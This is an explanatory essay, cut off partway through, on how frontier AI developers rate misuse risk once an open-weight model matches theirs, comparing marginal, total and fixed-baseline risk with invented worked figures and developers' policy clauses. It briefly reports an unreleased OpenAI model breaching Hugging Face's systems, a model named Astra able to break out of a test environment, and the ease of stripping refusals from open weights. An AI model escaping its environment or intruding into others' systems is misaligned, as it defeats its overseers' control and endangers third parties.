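# Absolute and marginal risk: how to rate a frontier AI model once an open-weight model matches it

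## How a risk rating works and what an open-weight release does to it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, rate the dangers of those models and choose safeguards to match. A risk rating assigns a level, such as "low" or "high", to one kind of harm. For example, someone might use the model to help make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Safeguards reduce the harm a model can do. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second AI system (a classifier) to screen conversations for misuse, verify users' identities, and protect the model's files from theft.

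A rating of this kind covers one company's model, and it becomes harder to assign when another organisation publishes a similarly capable model that anyone can download and modify. The developer's model still gets the same test scores and has the same safeguards, but an attacker who cannot get help from it can now use the new model instead. Some people conclude that the developer's rating should fall, because its model now adds less danger. Others would keep the rating where it was, because the model has not changed. One can also argue that the rating should rise, because the world has become more dangerous.

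### From threat model to rating

A rating starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI system and by what steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the twelve safety policies that developers had published by December 2025. The most common threats in those policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

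The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies have such thresholds. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known biological threat.

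The developer then tests the model against the threshold. Some tests compare the model's answers to a set of questions with those of biologists. Others are uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well novices do a task with the model and without it. A model that declined to answer would look harmless even if it were capable, so many of the policies also call for tests that draw out everything the model can do.

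If the model crosses the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons: classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most mature safety-critical industries compare these risks with a limit set in advance. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI has almost no comparable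 limits. Its developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues object that this captures whether a harm is possible but often neglects the circumstances that make it likely. One such circumstance is the existence of a rival model that anyone can download.

A developer might rate a model's dangerous capability or its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. A model with a high level of dangerous capability can have a low residual risk if its safeguards are good. A residual rating can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities, as one did in August 2026. Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed that February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The chats took place on platforms that collect human feedback,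 which the February assessment had not considered as a source of risk. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the missing filters had raised real-world risk, but said that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

No formula combines these pieces into a rating. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss models, describes the final choice of a risk level as a "holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models and available safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a detailed example. Its chapter on misaligned models in high-stakes settings starts with the threat model, identifies the models concerned, makes a chain of claims about their abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and concludes with an overall assessment of risk. Because the assessment is the conclusion of an argument, people who agree on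 all the evidence can still reach different assessments if they have different ideas of what is being assessed.

### What an open-weight release changes

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and offer the model through an app or an API, which allows other software to send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a scale of access from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to models released with their weights, training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the public release of the weights as the critical threshold.

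A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them after that. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which hinders casual misusers, but a motivated attacker can get a copy from someone who saved one.

An open-weight release also removes most of the safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can screen requests and close accounts, but it cannot do either for a copy on someone else's machine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. They say that only the model's safety training still applies after release, and that further training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo it. Ordinary users do not need to learn how to do this, because one professional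 team can remove the refusals and publish the resulting model.

Two things can limit the risk from an open-weight release. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is also a much more durable defence than training the model to refuse afterwards. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one at almost everything and still be of little use for making a pathogen.

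A rating therefore depends on parity in the domain it covers, meaning that the open-weight model is about as capable as the developer's model at the dangerous task in question. An open-weight model can reach parity in one domain well before it reaches parity overall. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on general benchmarks. But when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts that open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably.

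An open-weight model that matches the developer's model changes the developer's own contribution to risk only through substitution, which means attackers using the open model instead of the developer's. If every attacker would switch, the developer's safeguards no longer keep anyone from getting help.

### Total, marginal and fixed-baseline risk

Let S be the set of AI models available to people who might do harm, and let R(S) be the expected harm of a given kind when those models are available. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity and added up. It includes harm from people who use no AI at all. With "ours" standing for the developer's model, the three quantities in the dispute are these:

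- Total risk = R(S)
- Marginal risk = R(S with ours) − R(S without ours)
- Fixed-baseline risk = R(B with ours) − R(B without ours), where B is a reference set of models that stays the same whatever anyone releases. It might contain only the models of 2023, or no AI models at all.

Total risk describes the world as a whole rather than any one company. Marginal risk is how much total risk would fall if the developer's model were removed, so it depends on what everyone else has released. Fixed-baseline risk ignores other developers' releases. For a developer alone at the frontier, marginal and fixed-baseline risk are equal because S contains no comparable model from anyone else, and the company can use either measure without noticing that it has made a choice. The two measures differ once someone releases an open-weight model that matches the developer's.

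An extra model doesn't necessarily raise R(S), because defenders use AI too. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders inspect and adapt models on their own infrastructure and respond faster. If those gains outweighed what attackers got from the same model, its marginal risk would be negative. Tse and colleagues leave open whether that happens, and say it depends on whether defences spread faster than the capabilities attackers can reach.

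In AI, marginal risk has often been a test for open releases. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which releasing an open-weight model increases societal risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The dispute over ratings concerns the marginal risk of a closed model once a matching open-weight model is available.

Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A trial can show how much better novices do with a model than without it, even if nobody knows how many people are trying to build a weapon. Turning that difference into expected harm takes more work. One method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*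 (2025), is to estimate every step of an attack in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimate how much the models add. Subtracting a pre-AI baseline suits cyberattacks and weapons, which people managed before AI, but it fits less well for the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because there is no pre-AI rate of such events.

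### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk can be measured only against a specified baseline. Williams and colleagues list four baselines that people use for frontier AI.

One baseline is human performance without the model. In the simplest case, a tester compares the model's score on a task with a human's. Uplift studies come closer to measuring the risk itself by comparing how far people get with the model and without it. The people without the model usually still have other help, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model, explicitly or implicitly, with what a person can find through an internet search.

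Another baseline is the state of the world at an earlier date. OpenAI's biology threshold measures a novice's gain against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's measures the expected harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. In a footnote to its threshold for models that replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are all fixed, but they differ somewhat, so a model could add a good deal to the tools of 2021 and less to the models of 2023.

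The most convenient comparison is with the developer's own previous model, because the developer has both models and can run the same tests on each. This comparison measures only what the latest upgrade changes, and each new model becomes the baseline for the next.

The last baseline is a competitor's model. OpenAI used this baseline when it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models that people could already download. Several developers' policies also let them consider competitors' models when setting their own safeguards.

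An open-weight release becomes part of any baseline that includes competitors' models, while fixed baselines stay the same. A company can withdraw a closed model from the market, and the baseline then drops back, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody can effectively withdraw an open one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds that they are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. The paper distinguishes "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. For baselines that include existing AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether to count the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors, and whether to count systems that competitors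 have yet to build. The paper warns that if the baseline included these future systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### What "absolute risk" means

People often contrast marginal risk with absolute risk. "Marginal" always refers to a difference in risk, but "absolute" has several meanings, and some of them lead to opposite conclusions about what a developer should do when an open-weight model appears.

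Williams and colleagues use "absolute risk" for the total amount of risk, which goes up when a dangerous open-weight model comes out. Anthropic, in a single policy document, uses the phrase both for the risk left over from a threat after its own safeguards and for the level of risk that systems like its own impose "industry-wide". In the same document, it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the company's marginal contribution is limited once other developers' models are taken into account. Here "in absolute terms" most naturally means the risk the model would add if rivals' models were ignored (fixed-baseline risk), which an open-weight release does not change.

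"Absolute" also has an ordinary arithmetical sense, as the opposite of "relative". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because the same percentage can stand for very different numbers of deaths. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. In this sense, a marginal risk can be absolute too, if it is stated as a number of deaths or attacks rather than as a percentage. People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about whether "the absolute risk of this model is low" is true, because they read "absolute" differently.

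### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show how the three quantities behave. They are not estimates of how likely any real attack is.

In a hypothetical example, 50 actors attempt a certain kind of attack each year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with help from a capable AI model. A developer has such a model, and its safeguards stop 90% of the actors from getting that help.

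Without AI, the expected number of attacks is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. When the developer's model is the only one available, 5 of the 50 actors get help and 45 do not, so the expected number is 5 × 0.01 + 45 × 0.001 = 0.095 a year. The model therefore adds 0.045 attacks a year. Without safeguards, all 50 actors would get help, and the expected number would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year. The safeguards therefore reduce the model's addition from 0.45 (its inherent risk) to 0.045 (its residual risk).

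Now suppose someone releases an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards, and 60% of the actors use it. Without the developer's model, 30 actors would get help from the open model and 20 would get none, which gives 30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.32 attacks a year. The developer's model can help only the 20 actors who don't use the open one, and its safeguards stop 18 of them. With both models available, 32 actors have help and 18 don't, which gives 32 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.001 = 0.338 attacks a year, or about one every three years.

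| Expected attacks per year (invented) | Without the developer's model | With the developer's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Open-weight model available | 0.32 | 0.338 | 0.018 |

Fixed-baseline risk is always the difference in the top row, so it stays at 0.045. Marginal risk is the difference in the row that describes the actual world, and it falls from 0.045 to 0.018. Total risk more than triples, from 0.095 to 0.338.

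Marginal risk falls because the developer's model matters only to the 40% of actors who have not switched to the open-weight model, and 40% of 0.045 is 0.018. It would be zero if everyone switched and would stay at 0.045 if nobody did. When the two models are at parity, then, how far marginal risk falls depends entirely on the share of actors who switch.

Percentages would make the fall in the developer's contribution look much larger. Before the release, the developer's model raised the expected number of attacks per year by 90%, from 0.05 to 0.095. Afterwards it raises the number by less than 6%, from 0.32 to 0.338. The percentage increase is about a sixteenth of what it was, mostly because the baseline is higher. The number of attacks the model adds per year has fallen by 60%, from 0.045 to 0.018.

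The two models' marginal risks also add up to less than the total increase in risk. Together, the models raise the expected number of attacks from 0.05 to 0.338, an increase of 0.288. The open model's marginal risk is 0.338 − 0.095 = 0.243 and the developer's is 0.018, for a sum of 0.261. The remaining 0.027 comes from actors who could have got help from either model. Removing only one model would not have stopped them, so neither marginal figure includes them.

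The example simplifies by assuming that the open model equals the developer's in this domain, that an actor with both models does no better than an actor with one, that the number of actors stays at 50 however easy help becomes to find, and that the safeguards work as well on the 20 who stay with the developer's model as they did on the original 50. Changing any of these assumptions would change the numbers in the bottom row, in some cases by a good deal. The top row would stay the same because its baseline is fixed. This is convenient, but it also shows how much fixed baselines leave out.

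A company needs bands to turn these numbers into ratings. Suppose it calls anything under 0.02 attacks a year "very low", anything from 0.02 to 0.1 "low", and anything above 0.1 "high" (these cutoffs are also invented). Before the open release, the fixed-baseline and marginal risks are both 0.045 and the total risk is 0.095, so all three are rated "low". After the release, the fixed-baseline risk is still "low", the marginal risk is "very low", and the total risk is "high". A company might want different bands for the harm its own model adds and for the harm in the whole world. That would change the labels, but the marginal risk would still fall and the total risk would still rise.

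Holding, lowering and raising the rating are each right for a different purpose, so part of the dispute is about what a rating is for. If it is supposed to describe the product, so that a reader can compare this year's model with last year's, it should not change because someone else released an open-weight model. A rating that is meant to show how much safer the world would be without the model has to fall after that release. People who plan for attacks, in a health ministry or in the company's own security team, need to know that the expected number has risen from 0.095 to 0.338, which neither of the other figures shows.

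## The case for lowering the rating

A safeguard is valuable because it prevents harm. If a model refuses to help an attacker who can download an equally good model and ask that one instead, the refusal prevents very little. Classifiers still block some legitimate biologists and security engineers along with the attackers, and the people who build and test the classifiers could be doing other research. Even Williams and colleagues, who are critical of this reasoning, grant that scaling back safeguards seems intuitively reasonable when a similarly capable model lacks them.

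In the invented example of 50 attackers, the developer's safeguards prevent 0.405 attacks a year while its model is the only one available, reducing the number from 0.5 to 0.095. Once an equally capable open-weight model appears and 60% of the attackers use it, the same safeguards prevent only 0.162 attacks a year, reducing the number from 0.5 to 0.338. If all 50 attackers used the open-weight model, the safeguards would prevent no attacks but cost as much as before.

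Safeguards can be expensive to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of one new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The system watches for misbehaviour by the models themselves, a danger that a rival's release does not reduce, but the figure gives some idea of what serious safeguards cost.

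Supporters of a lower rating can also argue that the effort a high rating requires would be better spent elsewhere. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Tse and colleagues list among society's defences, can stop an attacker regardless of which model they used. Strict refusals may also push people from a service whose operator can spot misuse to downloaded models, whose developers cannot.

The argument is easiest to accept for protection against theft. A company might spend heavily to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights, but the service gains little from the theft if it can download equally capable weights for free. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when they set security measures, but it is less clear whether the code allows the same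 comparison for safety measures such as refusals. Even for theft, the argument requires the open model to match the company's model in every dangerous domain, because whoever steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities.

### From open releases to closed models

This reasoning grew out of a debate about whether developers should publish weights at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that evidence of a model helping with some harm is not enough. One also has to know how much the model adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing technology. They proposed six steps:

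1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist against it.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then reviewed published research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that this research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. Their framework could explain why the risk was low in some cases. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often completed different steps of the framework.

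The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. The 2026 edition defines marginal risk in much the same way. Tse and colleagues also cite that edition's caution that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

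A consensus on how to judge open releases does not settle how to rate a closed model. In the original debate, people who wanted to stop a release had to show that it would add risk. A closed developer that applies marginal risk is usually asking whether it may relax protections it already has or has promised. It also has to predict what attackers would do without those protections, which is a different question from whether a new model adds risk beyond existing ones.

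Other industries offer some precedent for measuring risk against what already exists. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In biosecurity, people sometimes think one more laboratory studying a virus adds fairly little risk if several already do, although those laboratories are strictly regulated. Comparison with a careless competitor is rarer, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

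### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

By October 2025, at least six AI companies had some version of the argument in their safety policies. OpenAI's is the most detailed. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, did not mention competitors' models in this way, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has a section headed "Marginal risk". It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

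- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- OpenAI judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

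The condition about overall risk is the harder one to meet, because it depends on how much total risk would rise if the safeguards were weaker. In the invented example, removing them after the open release would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.338 to 0.5 a year, an increase of almost half, which OpenAI could hardly call negligible. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is much easier to meet when the rival is an open-weight model. Anyone can remove such a model's refusals, so almost any working safeguard would be more protective.

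Under this clause, OpenAI could reduce the safeguards that go with a capability rating, but the rating itself would not change. The company measures a novice's gain in biology against the tools of 2021, so a model that is High before a rival's release is still High afterwards. A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause, because the company's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require public acknowledgement of that factor.

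Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow such a release, but only if the conditions above were met. OpenAI's framework also requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force, though OpenAI is rewriting it. In 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law. The new document leaves the Preparedness Framework in use and has no clause on competitors' safeguards. Its lowest tier for cyber risk includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", but it does not specify whether a downloadable model counts as such a resource.

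Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, and an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own announcement describes stronger monitoring, isolation and alignment work but gives no new wording for the marginal-risk clause. Before Astra's release, OpenAI was still assessing it against the existing Critical threshold.

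Anthropic had a clause of this kind earlier. Williams and colleagues trace it to the company's original policy of September 2023, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with government authorities.

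The October 2024 version was much broader because it no longer required an emergency, and Anthropic kept the new clause in its May 2025 revision. The clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the increase in risk attributable to it would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

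The clause committed Anthropic to telling people that the overall danger was high, so it is an odd basis for calling the danger low. OpenAI later promised to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but Anthropic made no such promise. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and now reports its own contribution to risk alongside a wider measure of risk.

### Google DeepMind and safeguards that need company

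Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of equally capable models adopts them. If one company guards its weights well and four others do not, a thief will go to one of the four.

The first version of the company's framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors. In the February 2025 version, according to Williams and colleagues, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it removed that sentence but kept the point, and added that it might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

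Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), was still the latest version the company listed in July. It repeats that certain measures lose much of their social value if the industry does not apply them broadly. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers, among other things, what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that its own deployment probably adds little marginal risk. It may also judge its security for a model's weights adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

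Google DeepMind does not extend the first of these allowances to every danger. Its list of considerations for deployment safeguards leaves out what other models can do when the model in question could greatly accelerate AI research. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for dangerous misuse capabilities, though the company can still accept less than it recommends. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI's team, explains that the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

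The point about collective adoption supports lower safeguards less than it may seem to. If a measure works only when every company adopts it, each one that drops out makes it less useful for the rest. A rule that binds them all is a better remedy than lowering safeguards.

### Comparisons built into the threshold

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other models earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. Under the February 2025 versions of their policies, which Williams and colleagues examined that October, a rival's release could keep a model from crossing the threshold at all. The model's developer would then have no safeguards to lower and no adjustment to announce.

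Meta had the strictest test. A model reached its critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Microsoft considered how much a model added to currently available tools and information, which it said included open-weight models. Amazon looked for material "uplift" beyond publicly available research or existing tools, and gave internet search as its example. Williams and colleagues think these might include other AI models, but Amazon did not say so explicitly.

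Meta's test goes wrong when either of two models could enable an attack. Without one, the attack would still happen with the other, so neither is uniquely enabling, and both developers could report that they were below the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all the owners liable, and Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims.

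Williams and colleagues describe what the six companies' clauses would permit, but give no example of a company using one to lower its safeguards. The changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 all strengthened its safeguards.

### Scaling precautions to the distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues apply a similar idea to open-weight developers. Their framework bases the precautions for a release on the gap between the new model and the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. At parity, developers should follow standard evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance. For models well below the frontier, a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry are enough.

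This saves effort where it would achieve little. Tse and colleagues supplement the comparison with domain-specific "red lines", and say that a developer whose model crosses one should suspend the release whatever its rivals have done. They also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. They add that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

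Distance from the closed frontier is only a rough guide to marginal risk, though. A closed model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen but refuse nearly everyone who asks. An open-weight model of the same ability then gives attackers help they did not have. In the invented example, the two models are equally capable, but the open one adds 0.243 attacks a year and the closed one 0.018. For an open-weight developer, it is more relevant to compare the model with the help attackers can actually get.

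The argument also becomes circular if both sides adopt it. The open-weight developer points to an equally capable closed model, and the closed developer then points to the open model, which has no safeguards. Standards could erode step by step even if each comparison is reasonable on its own.

### What the argument can justify

The case for lowering the rating depends on both parity and substitution, and a modest shortfall in either one changes the conclusion. Suppose all 50 attackers in the example use a weaker open model that raises their chance of success to 0.5% instead of 1%. They would then carry out 0.25 attacks a year. If the developer of the better model removed its safeguards and the attackers switched to it, the number would double to 0.5. A developer that overestimates the open model, which is easy to do from published test scores, could cause that increase while believing it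 had changed nothing.

Williams and colleagues point out that an open model can substitute for a closed one only if attackers know it can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. An attacker may stay with a famous closed model because he has never heard of the better open one or lacks the hardware to run it. Two models with different strengths may also do more together than either can alone.

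Substitution hardly applies to some harms. Bad medical advice or a chatbot's encouragement of a suicidal user reaches people who were not looking for a harmful model, so the number of people exposed grows with every service that drops its protections, whatever others have released. Substitution also hardly applies to models that escape their developer's control. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could double the probability of an escape. Astra's ability to break out of a test environment would be no less dangerous for OpenAI if another company had published a model with the same ability.

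Where parity and substitution hold, a developer can defend a lower marginal rating, but it needs to calculate the risk with weaker safeguards before it weakens them. In the example, the marginal risk falls to 0.018 attacks a year, or "very low" on the invented scale, partly because the developer's safeguards still stop 18 of the 20 attackers who have not switched. If the developer took the new rating as permission to remove those safeguards, its marginal risk would rise to 0.18 (0.5 − 0.32), which is "high" on the same scale. Without safeguards, the rating would stay "very low" only if at least 48 of the 50 attackers were already using the open model.

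A low marginal rating also does not predict how often attacks will happen overall. In the example, the developer's model adds only about one attack every 56 years, but attacks from all sources would still happen about once every three years.

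## The case for holding the rating to a fixed baseline

A developer that lowers its rating after an open-weight release has compared one model with the world at that moment. That comparison can be accurate, but if every developer repeats it after every release, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes how this can hide growing risk. With a post-AI baseline, which counts existing models, each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than what came before, while the total risk from AI becomes unacceptable. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, so the growth remains visible.

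The Frontier Model Forum's survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) illustrates the inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found in developers' policies. The Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before counting safeguards. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. A model that only matched a freely available rival could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Meta's.

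Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind a risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Clarifying the baseline takes almost no effort, but reducing aggregate risk is much harder because no single company controls it. Alaga and Chen ask developers to disclose a post-AI baseline, not to give it up, so the case for a fixed baseline goes somewhat further than their recommendations.

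### How small increases add up

If each model in a series raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% (an invented figure) over the level after the previous release, no single release looks alarming. After ten releases, though, the risk is about 63% higher than it was at the start, since 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63.

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
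|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

Compounding accounts for only a small part of this, since ten increases of 5% of the original risk would still come to 50%. The larger problem is that a developer using a moving baseline never has to add the increases up. If its policy called for a special review of any model that raised risk by more than 10%, none of the twenty releases would trigger one. With a fixed baseline, the second release would trigger a review, because risk would then be 10.25% above the starting point. Stating the limit as a number of attacks instead of a percentage would help a little, but the tenth release would still add only 7.8% of the original risk, which is below the limit.

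The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Williams and colleagues describe a slightly different way that risk could build up, the "boiling frog" dynamic, in which companies weaken their safeguards one at a time and each can reasonably judge that its own decision adds little risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies may gain a false sense of safety when they also measure themselves against their peers. These are all warnings about what could happen, and none includes a measurement showing that risk has risen this way.

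A fixed baseline reveals the gradual rise in total risk when each new model is more dangerous than the last. It works less well when the models are equally dangerous but their number grows. Suppose ten similar models each add 5% to the 2023 level of risk, because each reaches some attackers whom the others don't. Each developer can truthfully report a 5% increase, but total risk has risen by 50%, and no individual rating shows this, whichever baseline the developer uses.

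### How one careless release can lower everyone's standards

Unlike gradual drift, a race to the bottom can start with a single step. Williams and colleagues argue that when a company measures its risk against competitors, the least responsible of them sets the baseline for the industry. If one developer drops its safeguards, the others may quickly lower theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

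Drift and a race need different remedies. A company can detect drift by measuring against an old baseline once a year. That would do little to stop a race, because everyone involved can already see it happening. Each company in a race needs a reason not to lower its standards when the others do, and Williams and colleagues think a race is plausible unless a government or regulator can step in. A race might even start before the careless model exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggested that companies could be reckless because they expected others to be, and Anthropic's former clause applied even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold.

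OpenAI says its promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. This could work well between two closed developers. If each had to stay more protective than the other, the first to cut its safeguards would have to keep them at least slightly stronger than its rival's, and the rival could not then cut its own at all. An open-weight model with no working safeguards removes this limit, and only OpenAI's condition about overall risk would then restrict how far it could cut its safeguards.

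With several developers, each one's marginal risk can be very small even though the total risk is enormous. A discussion under the LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme example in which several developers try to build superintelligence. Its illustrative figures fit an 80% chance that each developer succeeds, independently of the others, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if anyone does. The chance of catastrophe is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three.

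Each of the three developers can correctly say that the risk would be only 2.88 percentage points lower without it. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 percentage points, although the total risk is 89%. If any one of them were the only developer, its risk would be 72%. A participant in the discussion adds that the marginal calculation ignores the possibility of coordination between the developers, and that each extra party makes it more likely that someone defects.

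### How railways choose what to compare with

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, and the comparison tends to keep standards up. In European transport, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. French law has applied a similar rule, GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), to metros, trams and other such systems since a 2003 decree. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French government's technical service for guided transport, explains how the builder of a new line can meet it.

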